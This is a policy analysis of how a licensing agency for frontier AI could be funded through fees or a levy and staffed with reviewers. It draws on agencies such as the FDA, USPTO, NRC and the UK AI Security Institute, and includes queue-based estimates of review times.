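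In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2013) tested whether fee funding gives the USPTO a reason to grant patents. They reasoned that when the office was short of money, it would most readily grant the patents that bring in the most fees. These are patents in technologies where owners usually renew, and patents for large companies, which don't get the discounts available to small ones. They found both patterns in more than two decades of grant rates.

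One objection is that inventions worth renewing may simply be better inventions, and large companies may file better applications. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) partly answered this in *The Failed Promise of User Fees* by looking at periods when the office's costs threatened to exceed its income. They found that in those periods the USPTO favored some technologies over others, with higher grant rates or shorter waits. This is fairly good evidence that money affects decisions across the office, though managers could produce the same result through hiring, production targets and guidance, without any examiner thinking about fees. The 2011 law made such shortages less likely by allowing the office to raise fees and build a reserve.

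Charging the full cost of a review before the decision would remove the agency's financial incentive to approve applications. Frakes and Wasserman have suggested higher patent examination fees, with a fund to subsidize small inventors who couldn't afford them.

The State Department's arms-export office also earns more when it approves more. The arms-export law in the U.S. Code (2012) requires registration fees but leaves the amounts to regulations. Since January 2025, a company with more than five approvals in a year has owed $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval above five, with a cap for low-value exports. A company with 105 approvals would normally pay $114,000. Charging for every application, whatever the decision, would also make heavy users pay more, but without rewarding the office for approvals.

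The FDA has a better fee rule than the USPTO because it gives the agency less financial incentive to approve applications. About 80% of the FDA's prescription-drug fees come from annual charges on products already on the market, but the law sets a target for total fee income, and the agency divides that total among the companies that owe fees. Approving one more drug therefore mainly reduces the other companies' shares.

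The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills applicants by the hour for reviews and covers most of the rest of its budget with annual fees on existing licensees. At $318 an hour, a review that took 50,000 staff hours would cost the applicant $15.9 million, so applicants have good reason to complain about unnecessary questions. The NRC gains little by asking them, because higher hourly income reduces the amount it needs to collect in annual fees. Slow reviews are still expensive for new companies, though developers of advanced reactors have paid less than half the normal rate since October 2025.

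### Faster drug reviews and the risks of deadlines

The FDA began charging drug companies in 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews. It negotiates performance goals with the industry every five years, and Congress then renews the fees. It currently aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months of a 60-day initial screening, and on 90% of priority applications within six months. Refusing an application also meets the deadline, so companies pay for a decision whether or not it is favorable.

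Reviews got much faster, as the FDA's median times cited earlier show. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Ernst Berndt, Adrian Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found that approval times fell by more than the existing trend would have predicted. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons did not change significantly. But withdrawals are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate increase.

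The extra staff may have mattered more than where the money came from. In *Approval Times For New Drugs* (2003), Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues found that reviews got faster as the FDA's drug center gained staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. If so, Congress could speed up licensing with an ordinary appropriation. Fees may still be the more reliable way to fund the staff, since drug companies agreed to pay when Congress had been unwilling to spend enough.

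Review deadlines may have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The paper originally reported that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were more than five times as high for the deadline group, with a very wide margin of error. FDA officials challenged the data and said the agency's records did not support the conclusion. The researchers corrected errors in their data but said the association remained.

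*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a larger follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. But drugs with doubtful safety records also take longer to review, so some of them might have caused problems whenever the FDA approved them. The link between deadlines and worse decisions is therefore plausible but unproven. A licensing agency could reduce the risk by letting reviewers extend a deadline once, in writing, when a test revealed something specific they needed to investigate.

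### The 25% payment on AI chips for China

The federal government can also profit from an approval without charging a license fee. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips and AMD its MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the government. On January 15, 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for these chips and began judging applications case by case. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) explains how a tariff that began at the same time appears to collect the money.

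Factories outside the United States make nearly all of these chips. BIS's more favorable policy covers only exports from the United States, so a company must first bring the chips into the country, where an independent American laboratory tests samples. The importer owes a 25% tariff on entry and can't claim it back when the chips leave for China. The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance ranges and exempts nearly all domestic uses, so in practice it falls on chips meant for China. Pillsbury notes that importers might avoid it through a customs procedure for goods that enter temporarily for testing.

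A direct charge would have faced Congress's ban on fees for export licenses and the Constitution's ban on export taxes. A tariff on imports avoids both in form, though a court might ask whether it is an export tax in substance.

If importers declared chips worth $4 billion, the government would collect $1 billion, more than twice BIS's budget request for 2027. The money goes to the Treasury, so BIS licensing officers have nothing to gain from approving a sale, but the officials who decide licensing policy can claim credit for the revenue. The president announced the payment and the approval of sales together, which is good evidence that the administration treated them as parts of one bargain.

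There is much less evidence that the payment affected individual decisions. Lutnick told a Senate committee in April 2026 that no H200 chips had yet been sold to China. The BIS rule also limits a company's shipments to China to half of what it has sent to American customers, and requires the exporter to show that the buyer will keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

The payment is hard to defend as a tax on risk, because the tariff is 25% whether the buyer is a hospital or a company with military customers, and neither the rule nor the tariff ties that figure to an estimate of harm. A tax on risk would charge $25 million for a sale expected to do $25 million of harm to national security, which would make the exporter take that harm into account, much as liability would. Any such payment should at least come after the security decision, and officials who did not make that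 decision should set it.

### When an agency has only a few rich applicants

The USPTO collects fees from so many applicants that it can offend any one of them without putting its budget at risk. An agency for frontier AI models might have only five applicants. If they shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget. Developers with budgets that large could easily afford the fee, but the agency would lose a fifth of its income if one of them stopped applying. A developer might avoid applying by delaying a release, launching only abroad or merging with a competitor.

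The case of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, suggests that fee funding can make a regulator lenient. The office was funded by the banks it supervised, the largest of which was Washington Mutual. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate report, found that Washington Mutual had supplied 12% to 15% of the office's income, and that examiners had identified hundreds of serious problems without forcing the bank to fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. The office also had reason to be lenient because banks could switch to a different regulator, which an AI developer couldn't do inside the United States. But a licensing agency might get a much larger share of its budget from a single frontier developer than the office got from Washington Mutual.

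Negotiating fees as the FDA does would also be riskier with only five companies. A few AI developers could agree on what they wanted before they met the agency, which is harder for hundreds of drug companies with different interests. The AI developers already supply some of the experts and computing power for government tests.

Funding the agency through taxes would remove this dependence, but a shutdown could then stop its work. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) lists permits and inspections among the activities that a lapse in funding can pause. If AI developers needed a license before release, a 43-day shutdown would block every new release unless the law let developers proceed without review. Congress could also cut the agency's budget after an unpopular license refusal, and a president could request less. In both cases, developers could influence the agency by lobbying politicians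 instead of by paying fees, and rich companies are good at lobbying.

### A levy that does not depend on approvals

Congress could instead charge every large developer a levy, whether or not it applied for a license that year. The levy could cover the companies Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate, those that spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. Congress would set the total, and each company would pay in proportion to its research spending.

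Suppose the total is $100 million and four developers spend $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. They would pay $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. If the smallest left the market, the other three would pay about $44 million, $33 million and $22 million, and the agency's income would stay the same. A company's bill would not change if the agency refused its model, and the company couldn't reduce the bill by holding back an application.

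The largest developer in this example still provides 40% of the money. It can't lawfully refuse to pay, but it can ask Congress to reduce the total. The remaining companies would also object if their shares kept growing, as nuclear operators did when other reactors closed. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting the NRC's annual fees for reactors. An AI levy would need a similar limit, with taxes covering any shortfall.

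A levy on research spending also misses developers that build dangerous models cheaply. They would still need licenses, and the agency could review their applications for free or for a small fee. Larger developers would object to subsidizing competitors, but a high fee would give small developers a reason to release models without a license.

The agency could combine the levy with other sources of funding. An hourly charge for reviews beyond a normal length would discourage incomplete applications, provided the money reduced the next year's levy instead of enlarging the agency's budget. Taxes could pay for the classified work and for outside auditors, who should not depend on the agency or the developers. A reserve equal to several months of spending would keep reviews going through a shutdown, but only if the law let the agency spend it without a new vote.

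Congress can lawfully fund an agency outside annual appropriations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request its next installment, and that July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. A levy would need a similar legal basis, and the statute should also require the agency's head to collect and spend enough to meet the agency's deadlines.

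## Staffing: estimates of people, time and pay

A levy could pay for reviewers, but a licensing agency for AI would also have to find people who can test a frontier model and persuade them to work for the government. CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain, and the European Commission's AI Office already employ such people. None of them issues licenses, so their experience is a better guide to hiring than to deciding license applications.

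### Three government testing bodies

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts the center's working budget at $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

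IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to run basic tests for the worst risks, and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI plan. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, before Anthropic announced Mythos. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he told a hearing in July 2026 that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it matched the share of Britain's government budget that goes to this work, but that figure is a poor guide to need because testing a model costs no more in a large country than in a small one.

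The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026 after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, although an official cited in Bennet's (2026) *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* said the appointment had been temporary from the start. The head of the center's parent institute was still filling in as director in November, according to the Associated Press. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and they would be hard to replace at a center this small.

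Britain spends about £66 million ($88 million) a year on its institute, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is eight to nine times CAISSI's appropriation. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026), the technology department that runs it. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute published its findings on Mythos only six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article republished by The Indian Express. It has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell its researchers how they train their models.

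The European Commission has enforcement powers but fewer testers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to frontier models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit responsible, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the unit had 38 people and that another 34 worked on regulation and compliance, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

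The EU's AI Office was slow to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months before the rules for advanced models began to apply in August 2025, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, of whom around 30 worked on the AI Act. The office had 145 staff by July 2026, but its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Eight AI safety think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

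### What governments can pay

Apart from senior leaders, employees of the British institute earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. IFP uses nearly the same figure, $195,200, for American staff, which is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Many of the institute's employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who turned down $2 million to join the government at these rates would give up about 90% of that pay. Matching that offer for 60 reviewers would cost $120 million a year, more than the British institute's annual budget.

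Governments can partly close the pay gap. The British institute pays a technical allowance on top of base salary, outside the usual government scale for digital jobs, according to a job advertisement reposted on Jobs Radar. For the United States, IFP suggests paying senior researchers and team leaders above the normal ceiling, either through special authorities for scientific and senior posts or by hiring outside the competitive civil service. The EU has less freedom. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes the EU's slow recruitment largely to rigid pay scales, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the British institute in 2025.

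Two departures are weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from Britain, which hired more than 100 technical people for a small fraction of what AI companies offer. These people had other reasons to join. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the AI Security Institute says it has direct lines to the prime minister's office. Its staff can also test models from competing companies, which no single developer can offer. A licensing agency could probably hire good people on similar terms, though it isn't known from the British example how many of the best candidates said no.

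### Many short cases or a few long ones

To work out how many people it needs, an agency has to know what its staff do, how often they do it and how long it takes. GAO found that BIS's workload figures cover the first two but not the time. BIS processed about 30,500 export applications in 2025, and its licensing arm had 218 positions in 2024, which gives a rough figure of 140 applications per position. If each person had 1,500 productive hours a year, that would allow at most 11 hours per application, even if nobody wrote rules or answered classification requests. About 9% of jobs across BIS were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. At that rate, each person in the licensing arm would have had about 154 applications.

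A licensing agency for frontier AI would have far fewer cases and spend far longer on each. The following example shows how its costs would add up. All four inputs are assumptions:

- 30 reviews a year
- 3,000 staff hours per review
- 1,500 productive hours per reviewer per year
- $400,000 a year for each reviewer's salary, benefits and overhead

The reviews would take 90,000 hours, or 60 reviewers working full time. They would cost $24 million a year, or $800,000 per review, not counting computing, security or support staff. IFP allows for one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, so 60 reviewers would need six to ten more people.

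The number of hours per review is the least certain input. The British institute's red team, which simulates attacks, took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new OpenAI model, but finding one weakness is much quicker than finding the full extent of what a model can do. Since late 2023 the institute has tested roughly a dozen models a year. If 100 people spent half their time on this testing, each model would take about 6,000 hours, and the agency in the example would need 120 reviewers and $48 million. This estimate is probably too high, because the institute was smaller in its early years.

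Testing AI agents could also lengthen reviews. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They have to examine every step to find out whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

Computing is harder to budget for. IFP sets aside 8% of its staff and overhead costs for it, or about $1.9 million a year and $64,000 per review in this example. That may be too little. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

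A short deadline means the agency must assign more reviewers to each model. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) explains that the 30-day limit in the June 2026 executive order reflects a worry that longer reviews might slow American innovation. A reviewer has about 125 productive hours a month, so finishing a 3,000-hour review in that time would take 24 people. With 60 reviewers, the agency could handle only two models at once, with 12 people left over.

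### Why an agency needs spare capacity

The 60 reviewers could finish 30 reviews a year only if they always had an application to work on. But some weeks would bring none and others two or three, and the agency could never recover the hours lost in the quiet weeks, so the backlog would keep growing.

The simplest model of a queue shows how much spare capacity helps. If an agency can complete μ reviews a year and receives λ applications a year, the average time from application to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years. An agency that can complete 40 reviews and receives 30 applications would take an average of 0.1 years, or about 37 days. If it lost a fifth of its capacity, it could still complete 32 reviews, more than the number of applications, but the average would rise to about 183 days. BIS's licensing arm lost nearly a fifth of its staff after the start of 2025, so a loss of this size is realistic.

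| Reviewers | Reviews they could complete in a year | Average time to a decision, with 30 applications a year | Annual cost of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | Grows without limit | $24 million |
| 64 | 32 | 183 days | $25.6 million |
| 70 | 35 | 73 days | $28 million |
| 80 | 40 | 37 days | $32 million |
| 100 | 50 | 18 days | $40 million |

The formula assumes that applications arrive at random, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the whole staff works on one application at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that no developer gives up and that conditions stay the same long enough for the average to settle, which could take years when the agency is near capacity.

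The average still rises sharply under different assumptions. If the agency divided its staff into four equal teams, each working on its own case, the average would rise from about 55 days to 204 after the same loss of capacity. If a single team handled everything but each review took exactly the same time, the average would rise from 23 days to 97. Applications may also cluster more than the formula assumes, because developers respond to each other's releases. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within 17 days of each other.

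Going from 64 reviewers to 80 would cost $6.4 million a year, or about $213,000 per application, and save an average of nearly five months. Most frontier developers would gladly pay that. In quiet weeks, the extra reviewers could build new tests or audit old decisions, but a legislature looking for savings could easily mistake them for surplus staff.

### Borrowed staff and conflicts of interest

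Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISSI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Britain's technology department brings in outsiders through its Expert Exchange Programme, and its AI institute takes people on secondment, a temporary loan from an employer that keeps their job open. American agencies can borrow staff from each other and, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. IFP considers these loans a stopgap that couldn't staff even its $26 million version of the center.

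Short tours also reduce capacity. Suppose the agency with 80 reviewers hires them for two-year tours, so that it replaces 40 every year, and each new reviewer loses three months to security checks and training. The agency then loses ten person-years of work annually, which cuts its capacity from 40 reviews to 35 and raises the average time to a decision from 37 days to 73. With four-year tours, the average would be 49 days.

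The people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the British institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion when the *New York Times* article appeared in May 2026, so a rule requiring officials to sell such stakes can cost them far more than any government salary could make up. If the White House rejected everyone with a history like Burns's, CAISSI would lose many of the best-qualified candidates.

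A licensing agency should set its conflict-of-interest rules before it hires anyone. It could keep former employees away from their old company's applications and still have enough work for them. If five developers each submitted six models a year, a reviewer who couldn't work on one company's models could still work on the other 24. But this rule wouldn't be enough for a reviewer who still owned shares in a developer, because refusing a competitor's model could make those shares more valuable. Reviewers should therefore have to sell their shares in all AI developers.

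Borrowing staff from developers is riskier than hiring their former employees, because borrowed staff expect to go back. Patent examiners were more lenient toward firms that later hired them, and borrowed staff already know who their next employer will be. Developers' staff could still explain how a model works or help set up a test, as OpenAI's did during the GPT-5.6 review, but they shouldn't choose the tests or decide the outcome.

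### Outside evaluators and other agencies

Private evaluation firms could do some of the testing. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted such firms, but the Associated Press notes that developers can limit what an evaluator sees or stop using it. A licensing agency could fix this by choosing and paying the evaluator itself and making full access a condition of the license. Its own staff should also repeat a few randomly chosen tests to catch careless work.

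Outside firms wouldn't end the shortage of experts, since they recruit from the same small group. They would be most useful when several applications arrived together, because the agency could pay for extra hours without employing someone all year. IFP's budget for CAISSI allows 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, which suggests that IFP expects the center to do most of the work itself.

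Other parts of government already have some of the expertise. IFP expects CAISSI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. IFP assigns few people to measuring the general ability of AI models, which AI companies already do well. Relying on outside expertise would keep the licensing agency smaller, but its deadlines would then depend on departments with other priorities, as BIS's deadlines do.

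### Routine cases and AI tools

The agency could save far more time by reviewing minor updates less thoroughly. If 10 of the 30 applications in the example were small changes to approved models and took 300 hours each instead of 3,000, the total would fall from 90,000 hours to 63,000, and the agency would need 42 reviewers instead of 60. Junior staff could handle these cases under written rules, with a senior reviewer checking a random sample.

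The agency would find it difficult to decide which updates are minor. A developer might describe a large gain in ability as routine, so the agency would have to run a short set of standard tests before accepting that description. IFP expects that tests could last for many years before they need major changes, which would free the people who build them for other work. That seems optimistic, because new models quickly reach top scores on existing tests.

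AI tools for reviewers have a modest record so far. In Britain's technology department, 57% of staff estimated that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. An hour is less than 3% of a working week, but even a small gain matters when an agency is near capacity. If AI tools let the agency with 64 reviewers complete 33 reviews a year instead of 32, the queue formula gives an average of 122 days instead of 183.

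Sorting many similar files is a more promising use of AI. AI helps British hospitals analyze more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, and the Treasury credits it with reducing the average wait for a follow-up scan from 6.3 days to 5.6. An export agency could similarly use AI to spot missing documents or send unusual applications to the right specialist. At the American patent office, examiners have complained about older AI tools and officials are hopeful about newer ones, but it isn't yet clear how much AI helps.

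In reviews of AI models, AI may help most by reading test records. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem or whether the question was faulty. An AI system could read all of it and mark suspicious passages for a person to check. The British red team already uses software to send a model thousands of prompts.

The strongest AI models come from the companies the agency would regulate, and a model might miss the same faults in its successor that its developer missed. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits, along with other support, to a new British biosecurity laboratory. A licensing agency that accepted such a gift would depend even more on its own applicants. It should pay for the models it uses, choose them from more than one developer, and regularly plant known faults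 in test records to see how many the models find.
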